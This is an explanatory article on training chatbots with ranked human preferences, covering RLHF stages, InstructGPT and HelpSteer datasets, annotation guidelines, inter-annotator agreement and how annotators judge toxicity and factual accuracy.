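# Training a chatbot on ranked responses: human rankings by criterion, reinforcement learning and company-specific data

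## What it means to train a chatbot on ranked responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's judgments of its responses. A person reads several responses to one prompt and ranks them by a stated criterion, such as factual accuracy or readability. Developers use many such rankings to train a second model that gives any response a numerical score, then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. OpenAI credited the method when it announced ChatGPT in 2022, and developers of the leading chatbots have used versions of it since.

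### From predicting text to answering questions

Underneath a chatbot is a language model, a program that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model takes in the text so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

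$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

If the passage opens with a fixed prompt $x$, the same model gives a probability distribution over possible responses $y$. All the later training described below moves probability from some responses to others.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next at each position. Models often train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more from the web, books and code, according to the RLHF Book's course slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

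Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

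As Hanada (2026) notes in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a base model may also answer a question with several related questions, since a document could plausibly continue that way. Adding "please give me the answer" to the prompt helps a little, but changing the model is a better fix.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest such change. Developers collect prompts together with good responses and carry on with next-token training on those pairs. Usually they leave the prompt out of the calculation, so that the model learns to predict responses and not users' questions. For a prompt $x$ and an example response with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, training lowers the loss

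$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for each token given the prompt and the earlier part of the response. The loss is small when the model would have been likely to write the example itself. Around the time of ChatGPT some ten thousand human-written examples made a competitive dataset. The usual figure is now nearer a million, and other language models write most of the responses, though Lambert's *Lecture 2* adds that developers still need people for unfamiliar tasks, such as professional work in health care and law.

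### What imitation leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning produces a model that answers, which is enough for some purposes. Its limits come from the loss, which measures how closely the output resembles the examples. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why closer resemblance doesn't always mean higher quality. The loss doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, because both are departures from the example. It also pushes the model to reproduce every example, including careless ones. Finally, the model is trained to continue human text but in use has to continue its own, so it can drift into passages unlike anything in the training data.

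Human-written examples are also limited by what their writers can do. Lambert thinks it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. For example, if a prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue, one response might be that molecules in the air scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Another might be that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". Many readers who could not have written the first response would easily pick it as the better one.

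A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a record of which one the reader chose. The chosen response only has to be the better of the two, so it may still be poor or even incorrect. The rejected response is also useful because it gives an example of what the model should do less often, which a set of example answers to imitate does not provide.

Stiennon and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured the difference on summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators compared each model's summary with the one the post's author had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons 61 percent of the time, and those of a model ten times larger that had only imitated the authors' summaries 43 percent of the time. Part of the advantage came from length, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. Length accounted for about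 a third of the gap for the 6.7-billion-parameter models. After correcting for length, annotators still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 percent of the time.

For general requests, rather than the narrow task of summarizing, the best early evidence comes from InstructGPT, a set of models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 73 percent of the time, their annotators preferred InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter model whose training had stopped at supervised fine-tuning. Annotators who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences, so the gain did not come only from fitting the tastes of the people who did the ranking.

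Lambert recalls that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase for a while, and that many companies doubted they needed RLHF at all. In 2023, the LIMA project ("Less Is More for Alignment") fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses and got high-quality answers. LIMA proposed that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which style to answer in. Lambert thinks the LIMA team observed something real but drew the wrong lesson from it. A few thousand examples greatly change a model's style and raise its scores on chat tests, but the improvement does not always carry over to harder abilities. Cost probably contributed to the doubts too, because groups working in the open could not afford data budgets of \$100,000 to \$1 million.

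### The pipeline

In reinforcement learning, a policy determines what an agent does in a given situation, and a reward is a number that measures how well it did. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. By trial and error, it learns a policy of heating when the room is cold. In RLHF, the policy is the chatbot, represented as the distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. The reward is harder to obtain because no instrument measures the quality of an answer the way a thermometer measures temperature, so RLHF derives it from human rankings.

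The work goes in this order, with the quantities from InstructGPT:

1. Example responses. A team of about 40 contractors wrote responses to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 base model to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Ranked responses. The fine-tuned model produced several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ordered them from best to worst.
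3. Reward model. OpenAI trained a separate model on those orderings to take in a prompt and a response and put out a single number, higher for the responses that people had preferred.
4. Reinforcement learning. The chatbot wrote new responses to about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more probable.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the human rankers. It learns from a limited number of human judgments and can then score as many new responses as the training needs. The weakness is that the chatbot is now trained on an estimate of human judgment. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot strayed from its fine-tuned starting point, which kept it near the kind of text that the reward model had learned to score.

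Supervised fine-tuning corrects the model token by token against one fixed text, while the reward model gives a single score to a complete response. The chatbot can earn a high score with wording that no annotator wrote.

Developers can repeat the process by collecting new rankings of the improved chatbot's responses, training a new reward model and doing more reinforcement learning. Meta documented five such rounds for its Llama 2 chat models. However many rounds there are, the resulting chatbot reflects the people who ranked the responses and the instructions they were given. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

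### Two meanings of "instruction tuning"

"Instruction tuning" has two meanings, which can confuse newcomers. Lambert uses "instruction tuning", "instruction fine-tuning" and "supervised fine-tuning" interchangeably for the imitation stage, as does much of the research literature. An older, narrower use refers to collections such as FLAN and T0, which rewrite public language-processing datasets, such as those for translation and classification, as written instructions with known answers. Hanada says the original FLAN project used 62 datasets, with up to 30,000 examples from each.

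In the wider sense, instruction tuning is all the training that turns a text predictor into a model that does as people ask, including the stage that learns from comparisons. The name InstructGPT fits this sense because it refers to the model at the end of the whole pipeline. The wider sense is the relevant one for ranked responses, and "supervised fine-tuning" here means imitation alone. The distinction also matters in practice. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, and annotators preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the two resulting models 78 and 79 percent of the time. This was partly because of the tasks in those datasets. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

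### Origins

The method began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognize but not demonstrate, such as moving a robot with many joints and a very inhuman body. They showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the standard tasks they tried, and about an hour taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Two years later, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text. With 5,000 comparisons, each a choice of the best of four continuations, they trained a version of GPT-2 to write in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and people preferred the result to the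 untuned model's writing 86 percent of the time. But their summarization models, even after 60,000 comparisons, mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because the instructions told annotators to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, communicated much more closely with their annotators, and got the summaries described above. Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to general instructions in 2022 and found that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT with the same methods and a slightly different way of collecting data.

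### Ranked data in 2026

Developers no longer rely only on human rankings. When a program can check a response, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or code that must pass a test, they can reward correctness directly, and this training takes up a fast-growing share of the computing work. Developers still use comparisons for what a program cannot check, such as tone, clarity and the small things that make one correct answer more useful than another. Some recipes combine the two methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek finished its R1 model with a round of reinforcement learning that used automatic checks for reasoning problems and preference-trained reward models for general requests. Lambert writes that models trained heavily on checkable problems "still utilize large amounts of RLHF".

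The comparisons can also come from another language model, and many teams new to the method skip human data because collecting it is slow and expensive. Large companies evidently still pay for it. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists human-preference data beside instruction-tuning data and reinforcement learning data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists both human annotation and model-generated data among Anthropic's sources. Google also sells the technique to customers. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a service that takes a company's own preference pairs, and recommends it for subjective preferences that are hard to capture through supervised fine-tuning alone.

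It is unclear how much any of these models relies on human rankings. Google's summary gives no proportions, and Lambert says the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

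## How a person ranks a set of responses

How an annotator ranks a set of responses depends on the annotator's judgment and on what other people decided beforehand, such as which responses to show and which qualities to emphasize in the guidelines.

The choice of criterion can turn an order upside down. In an invented example, a retailer refunds any purchase within 30 days. A shopper who bought a blender two days ago asks the retailer's chatbot for their money back, and the chatbot produces four responses:

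| | Response | Accuracy | Non-toxicity | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Yes, we can refund the blender. You bought it two days ago, and our limit is 30 days." | 1st (tied) | 1st (tied) | 2nd |
| B | "Pursuant to the returns policy, merchandise tendered within thirty (30) days of purchase shall be eligible for reimbursement, and the item in question so qualifies." | 1st (tied) | 1st (tied) | 4th |
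| C | "Of course! I'm sorry the blender didn't suit you. You have 60 days to get your money back, so there's no rush." | 4th | 1st (tied) | 1st |
| D | "Yes, you get a refund, two days being less than the 30-day limit, which most people could have worked out without bothering us." | 1st (tied) | 4th | 3rd |

A is correct, polite and clear, while B is correct but legalistic. C is warm and very clear but gives the wrong refund limit, and D gives the right limit but insults the shopper. A would probably rank first for overall quality, since it comes first or second on every criterion. But an annotator who ranks only by readability has to put C first despite this error. The error is easy to miss because this shopper qualifies under either limit. Annotators will catch it only if they know the retailer's policy.

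### The annotators and their task

For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had a team of about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt. They had chosen the contractors partly by a screening test, in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked sample responses and wrote responses to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75 percent agreement with their own judgments on the flagging and ranking. Nineteen contractors later answered a voluntary survey. Three quarters of them were under 35, and there were more Filipinos and Bangladeshis than Americans.

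More recent projects can be much larger. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 samples that the chip company Nvidia released for anyone to use. Each sample has a conversation and only two candidate responses, which three to five annotators judged independently. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. People with a relevant degree judged the science questions, people who had worked as software engineers judged the code, and fluent speakers judged the material in 13 languages other than English.

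### Choosing prompts and responses

The prompts should resemble what people will ask the finished chatbot. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's Playground website, where a recurring notice told them that OpenAI could train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues filtered personal information out of the training prompts, dropped prompts that shared a long opening, and took no more than about 200 from any one customer. They also split the training and test sets by customer, so that the model was tested on prompts from customers whose prompts it hadn't trained on. People rarely typed instructions into the original GPT-3, so there were few suitable prompts for the first models, and the contractors had to write them.

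For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues sampled prompts from two public collections of real chatbot conversations, WildChat-1M and ShareGPT, to cover a range of topics, languages and difficulty levels. They generated responses with 17 models, and the two responses to each prompt always came from different models. InstructGPT's responses, by contrast, came mostly from OpenAI's fine-tuned model.

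The candidates also need to differ in the quality that annotators are judging. If all four blender responses had given the right refund limit, they would have tied on accuracy. Wang, Dong and colleagues deliberately varied the responses in *HelpSteer2*, an earlier Nvidia dataset. They used models of several sizes from three generations, trained by different methods, and had people write about 6 percent of the responses.

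Good interfaces hide which model wrote each response, since an annotator who recognizes the newest model may favor it. They also shuffle the responses, because position can affect the choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. The annotators may have favored whatever they had read last, or stronger models may have happened to write more of the second responses. If the software assigns positions at random, a habit of choosing the second response adds noise to the data but doesn't consistently help any one model.

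### Reading the guidelines and giving reasons

Guidelines tell annotators what to do when a response is good in one way and bad in another. OpenAI's contractors had to put helpfulness to the user first when they ranked responses for InstructGPT's training. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. A much more helpful response could still rank higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one like medical advice or loan applications.

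Responses C and D would be hard to rank against each other under the evaluation rules, since C misinforms the shopper and D insults them. The guidelines advise annotators to ask which response is more likely to harm the user, and to mark a tie if the answer isn't clear.

The HelpSteer3 guidelines put overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness and completeness, then coherence and clarity. Length and complexity of language should normally matter only when the responses are otherwise equal. Annotators also have to weigh mistakes by their importance rather than count them. In the guidelines' example, the question is who won the 2024 European football championship, and a response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England but gets both details right.

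HelpSteer3 annotators flag and skip prompts that contain personal information or requests for medical or legal advice, or that require knowledge from after July 2024. For the rest, they may check facts with a search engine but may not use AI tools. They rate each response on five scales, choose between the two responses, and explain the choice in 10 to 50 words.

These explanations give some idea of what annotators paid attention to. Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found that about half mentioned correctness and about half mentioned coherence. About 31 percent contained a word about length or detail, such as "concise" or "thorough", even though length has little weight in the guidelines. Length may not have decided those choices, since a missing detail can also make an answer incomplete.

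OpenAI's contractors also rated responses before ranking them. They scored each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content, and then put the whole set in order. Rating first makes annotators consider each quality separately, but the comparison may then just repeat the ratings. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) describes a protocol for synthetic speech in which the overall choice comes first. Raters hear two anonymous samples in random order and make that choice, which the software locks before showing the six more specific criteria, so raters can't change it to match their later reasoning.

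### Ties and invalid responses

OpenAI encouraged its contractors to mark ties when responses seemed similar in quality. Annotators for the HelpSteer preference datasets can't mark ties. They choose one of six statements, three favoring each response, that range from "slightly better" to "much better." Wang and colleagues forced a choice so that annotators would look more closely at small differences. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, an annotator who considers two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one.

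Forcing annotators to choose between two responses is reasonable for overall quality but can mislead when the criterion is narrow. If responses A and B are equally accurate, an annotator who has to pick the more accurate one must choose for some other reason, perhaps that A is shorter. The dataset then records a difference in accuracy that doesn't exist.

Ties can also reappear when a team combines several people's judgments. The strength scale runs from −3 to 3 without a zero, but if two annotators slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, the average is −0.33, which rounds to 0. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22 percent of samples had averages that rounded to 0, and Wang and colleagues left them out of training.

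The seventh option, "Neither response is valid", is for pairs so bad that choosing a winner would be pointless. In HelpSteer3-Preference, a single vote for it removes the sample. Without this option, a response could be recorded as preferred merely because it was slightly less bad than the other. The speech protocol has separate options for "Both Good" and "Both Bad", which a plain tie would combine.

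### Rankings, comparisons and ratings

A full ranking produces many comparisons from one sitting. An ordering of $K$ responses without ties contains

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

preference pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The readability ranking of the blender responses gives all six pairs. The accuracy ranking gives only three, A over C, B over C and D over C, because the other three pairs are ties. Pairs from one ranking are also less informative than the same number of separate judgments. An annotator who misreads C in the readability ranking may get three of the six pairs wrong at once. And a plain order doesn't show whether first place was a narrow win or an easy one.

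Judging responses gets harder as the set grows. For Nvidia's original HelpSteer dataset, annotators judged four responses to each prompt. Wang and colleagues cut this to two for HelpSteer2 to reduce the mental load and get better ratings. Each response needed a score on five attributes, so an annotator now gave 10 scores per prompt instead of 20. The responses had also become longer, averaging about 1,500 characters, up from 500. Using fewer responses probably helped, but the effect is hard to isolate because the team also went from one annotator per response to at least three and added more quality checks.

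Comparing even two responses can take several minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators spent 419 seconds choosing between two long responses to a deliberately difficult prompt, and only 455 seconds when they also marked particular passages. Most of the effort seems to go into reading and thinking, so it makes sense to ask annotators for more than a single choice once they have done that.

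A strength scale can get more information from a pair of responses by separating narrow wins from clear ones, but people use the scale differently. Two vendors supplied the annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference. Scale AI's annotators most often called one response clearly "better", while the annotators from Translated, who handled the languages other than English, gave more hedged judgments near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that Translated's prompts were easier and so the responses differed less. Either way, "better" from one group may not mean the same as "better" from the other.

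Absolute ratings score each response separately, for example from 1 to 5. They allow comparisons between prompts and show when both responses are poor, which a ranking cannot do. But they often miss small differences. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. For example, two blender responses could both deserve a 4 for readability even if nearly everyone found one slightly easier to read.

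Ratings and rankings can also contradict each other. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both separately for the same responses and converted the ratings into an order. The two methods gave the same result in only 40.6 percent of 500 human comparisons. In about 45 percent, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and in the remaining 14 percent the two methods gave opposite winners. Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people, and the responses with conflicting results tended to be close in quality. In one case, though, annotators who ranked preferred a dense response to a dull one, while those who rated marked the dense one down for its density.

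HelpSteer2-Preference reports much closer agreement between the two formats, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of preference. But its annotators gave both judgments in one sitting, so the scores could easily have influenced the preferences. The result from Bansal and colleagues better indicates what happens when a team uses only one format.

The format can affect which chatbot looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then judged the chosen responses against a reference model's. When they compared responses directly, the ranking-based system won 45.1 percent of the time and the rating-based one 39.2 percent. When they scored the responses instead, this advantage disappeared.

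Studies of images tend to find comparisons more consistent than ratings, although the evidence is limited. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators were unanimous on 42.4 percent of image pairs but gave identical scores to only 5.7 percent of images. This exaggerates the difference, because a pair had three possible answers and an image had five possible scores. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants were also more consistent when they compared than when they rated. Comparing saved little time, because each judgment took only about ten seconds.

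### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is how often two annotators make the same choice. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed 72.6 percent of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time, so the test evidently wasn't necessary to reach this level. The remaining disagreement doesn't have to mean carelessness. Ouyang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's own researchers agreed only 73 percent of the time when they compared summaries for the 2020 project.

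Raw percentages are hard to interpret because people sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if the annotators chose independently, picking each option as often as it appears in the data. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With two equally common options, chance agreement is 50 percent, so 72.6 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.45. This is only a rough estimate for InstructGPT because its annotators could also mark ties.

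On a scale with several steps, a small disagreement should count less than a large one. The HelpSteer projects therefore use a quadratic-weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which one annotator chose step $i$ and the other chose step $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Under this formula, a four-step disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-step disagreement.

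Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. They calculated it after filtering out disagreement, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's results, which look far worse. For each sample they kept the three judgments closest to one another, and they discarded the sample if those still differed by more than two points. If five annotators give a pair scores of −3, −1, 2, 2 and 2, the filter keeps the three 2s and the sample shows perfect agreement, although two of the five preferred the other response. Choosing the closest three of five would raise the measured agreement even if everyone had answered at random.

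In HelpSteer2-Preference, which used a similar procedure, the same kind of filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. It rose to 0.878 when Wang and colleagues also removed samples with an average preference of about zero. HelpSteer3's analysis includes such samples, so its 0.890 is probably better compared with 0.843. A high kappa after filtering shows that the remaining judgments are consistent with one another, but two annotators judging a new pair of responses may agree less often.

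Filtering is useful because it removes mistaken judgments that would interfere with a model's training. But it also removes judgments that reflect real differences in taste, so the finished dataset contains fewer of those differences. The amount discarded can be large. For HelpSteer2, about half of all the annotations collected were left out of the dataset.

Agreement also depends on the criterion. In HelpSteer2, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first annotations to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept the closest judgments. Dropping samples with wide disagreement raised it to 0.791. Kappa for coherence started at 0.169 and reached only 0.428, possibly in part because nearly all the responses were coherent and annotators had only small differences to judge.

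More raters per item make the average judgment more reliable, but the cost rises quickly. For spoken responses, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that moderate reliability took three or four raters per item, and that good reliability would cost about nine times as much as a single rater. These numbers may differ for text.

### Annotators who secretly use AI

All of this assumes that the judgments come from people. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several of them for using AI in their work. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, one of the companies involved, said that its contracts prohibit the use of language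 models and that it removes contractors immediately after confirming they used one to complete a task.

The companies have other contractors check for AI use, mostly by eye. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, these reviewers must not use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable, or tell a contractor why they are suspicious, because that would help people hide it. They look for repetitive wording, too many em dashes and work finished very quickly. The first two signs appear only in written text, so a contractor who asks a chatbot which response is better and clicks on its choice leaves reviewers much less evidence. It isn't known how common this is. One contractor told Cox that "there are tons that have been caught" in a group of thousands, but that is one person's impression.

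A contractor who submits a chatbot's choice gives the developer a model's judgment instead of the human one it paid for, and agreement statistics may not reveal this. Bansal and colleagues compared individual choices with the majority choice of three people. A fourth person matched the majority 62.7 percent of the time and GPT-3.5-Turbo matched it 60.5 percent of the time, with half credit when only one side marked a tie. By that measure, someone who copied the chatbot's choices would have seemed almost as reliable as an honest annotator. If several annotators consulted the same chatbot, their agreement with one another could rise.

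Carelessness and sabotage are easier to catch. Another contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox about either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response. When three to five people judge every pair, the filter will often remove a deliberately wrong answer as an outlier, and a vendor can drop anyone who keeps disagreeing with the rest, as Scale AI did for HelpSteer2. When only one person judges each pair, there is no other answer to compare theirs with, so a false preference goes into the training data.

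## Judging toxicity, factual accuracy and readability

Annotators need a definition of each criterion and a way to check it before they can rank responses by it. Most people can recognize an insult by reading it, but they may have to look up a date to verify it, and they can't judge a text's readability without knowing who will read it. How annotators check a response affects both how often they agree and how often they are right, since a group can agree on a wrong answer.

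### Toxicity

For one test of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues defined toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Annotators gave a response 0 if it wasn't toxic, 1 if it was slightly toxic or some people could consider it toxic, and 2 if it was unambiguously toxic. The prompts were the openings of sentences, and some were already abusive, so annotators also compared the response's toxicity with what they would expect after that opening. On this second scale, they gave −1 to a mild continuation of an abusive sentence and 1 to abuse after an innocent opening.

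This definition works for insults, but it misses polite responses that are harmful, such as a courteous explanation of how to poison a neighbor's dog. It may also catch responses that only quote abuse. An accurate summary of a witness's account of a racist attack, for example, may have to include what the attacker shouted. So it helps to ask separately whether the response itself demeans anyone, whether it would help or encourage someone to do harm, and whether any abusive words in it are someone else's. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on moderation systems that made a similar mistake, confusing people's recollections of hate crimes with hate speech and harming the victims' mental health.

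OpenAI first asked its contractors whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. A toxic sentence could hurt someone chatting with a customer assistant, yet be useful to a team training a toxicity detector. Many customers were just experimenting when they wrote their prompts, so the contractors had little idea of the eventual use. The contractors instead answered narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response was inappropriate for a customer assistant, whether it denigrated a protected class, and whether it contained sexual or violent content. Another question, whether the response gave harmful advice, still required some guesswork about consequences.

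Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, tested narrow questions against a broad one. They were developing Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web, and had written specific rules for it, such as a ban on threatening statements. Two annotators independently judged each dialogue against the specific harm rules and also against a general rule not to make harmful statements. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

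$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so the scale has the same meaning as kappa's. Alpha was 0.37 for the general rule and 0.53 when the team combined the answers about specific rules into a single verdict on whether the chatbot had broken any harm rule. The general rule was still useful for finding gaps in the specific ones. In at least 19 of 566 dialogues where people tried to make the chatbot break the general rule, they found harms that no specific rule covered.

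### Who is judging

Better questions don't remove all disagreement, because people differ in what offends them. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 short posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts, such as a complaint about painful mosquito bites, contained swearing but no insult. Five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing.

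People who scored higher on a questionnaire about racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less racist (correlation −0.57), while people who believed that hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (correlation 0.53). More conservative annotators tended to find the African American English more toxic, and those with traditionalist attitudes objected more to the swearing. Beliefs made more difference than race did. On average, Black participants rated the offensiveness of the prejudiced posts at 3.85 out of 5, and white participants at 3.59. A second study of 571 posts again linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of prejudiced posts.

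Two groups of annotators could follow the same definition of toxicity and still disagree about a response that swears cheerfully, with one group ranking it low and the other high. It helps to decide in advance whether swearing counts as toxic when it isn't aimed at anyone.

Suvarna and colleagues compared how members of a group and outsiders judge toxicity. They collected about 40,000 ratings of whether posts would be toxic to the group they concerned, using 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Asian people. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. But for posts about Asian people, outsiders tended to miss harm that members recognized.

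When Suvarna and colleagues added a comment before and after a post, some posts about Muslims, Black people and women changed from harmless to toxic, while posts about the other groups tended to change from toxic to harmless. Language models wrote both the posts and the comments, so the rates may differ for real conversations. The result is still a good reason to show annotators the whole conversation, not only the last response.

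Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating group members' ratings as the correct ones. This makes sense when the question is whether a post would hurt that group, but it leaves a lot of disagreement to resolve, with alpha ranging from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. Annotators' backgrounds explain only part of such disagreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares several datasets, including one on toxicity with an alpha of 0.27 and one on chatbot safety with an alpha of 0.24. Annotators' demographics, especially age, helped predict the toxicity ratings but were little help with the safety ratings, perhaps because judgments of harmfulness are more complex. Recruiting a balanced group of annotators would make a safety dataset more representative, but probably not much more consistent.

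How to handle disagreement between annotators depends on what the data is for. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which set one interpretation for everyone to apply, from descriptive ones, which are meant to record the range of opinion. A company that has already decided what its chatbot may say needs prescriptive guidelines and can reasonably settle disagreements by majority vote. With descriptive guidelines, a majority vote discards the range of opinion that the project set out to collect. Teams that reuse someone else's toxicity data often can't tell whose opinions they are getting, because more than half of the datasets in the survey include no description of the annotators.

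### Factual accuracy

A response is accurate if its checkable claims are true and it doesn't mislead the reader. The second condition matters when the question contains a mistake. In an example from OpenAI's guidelines, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. Replying that the reason is unclear would be misleading, because Clinton never went to jail. A good response would correct the premise.

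If the prompt includes a document, annotators also need to check whether the response matches it. This is different from checking whether the response is true, because a faithful summary can repeat an error in its source. In the blender example, annotators have to check the chatbot's response against the retailer's returns policy rather than rely on general knowledge.

The most careful way to judge factual accuracy is to check one claim at a time. Suppose a response says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, is the tallest structure in Paris and is 500 meters high. An annotator who judges the response as a whole might accept it because it sounds right, but one who looks up each claim will find that the first two are correct and that the tower is about 330 meters high.

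Some of Sparrow's developers used this method on 200 conversations, half with Sparrow and half with an earlier version that couldn't search. They checked each claim against general knowledge and outside sources, ignoring any evidence the chatbot provided, and rated it on a five-step scale from false to true. They left out small talk and anything they were unsure about. They rated 82 percent of Sparrow's responses true or mostly true, compared with 63 percent for the earlier version. If only fully true responses count, the figures fall to 63 and 44 percent. The developers were judging their own system on ordinary questions, and they acknowledge that questions it would get wrong weren't hard to find.

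This takes too long for tens of thousands of comparisons. When Sparrow searched the web, Glaese and colleagues therefore showed their regular annotators its response next to a passage of up to about 500 characters from the page it had used. Before choosing the best response, the annotators judged whether each response with such a passage was plausible and whether the passage supported it. They judged 78 percent of the responses with evidence from Sparrow's best version to be both plausible and supported.

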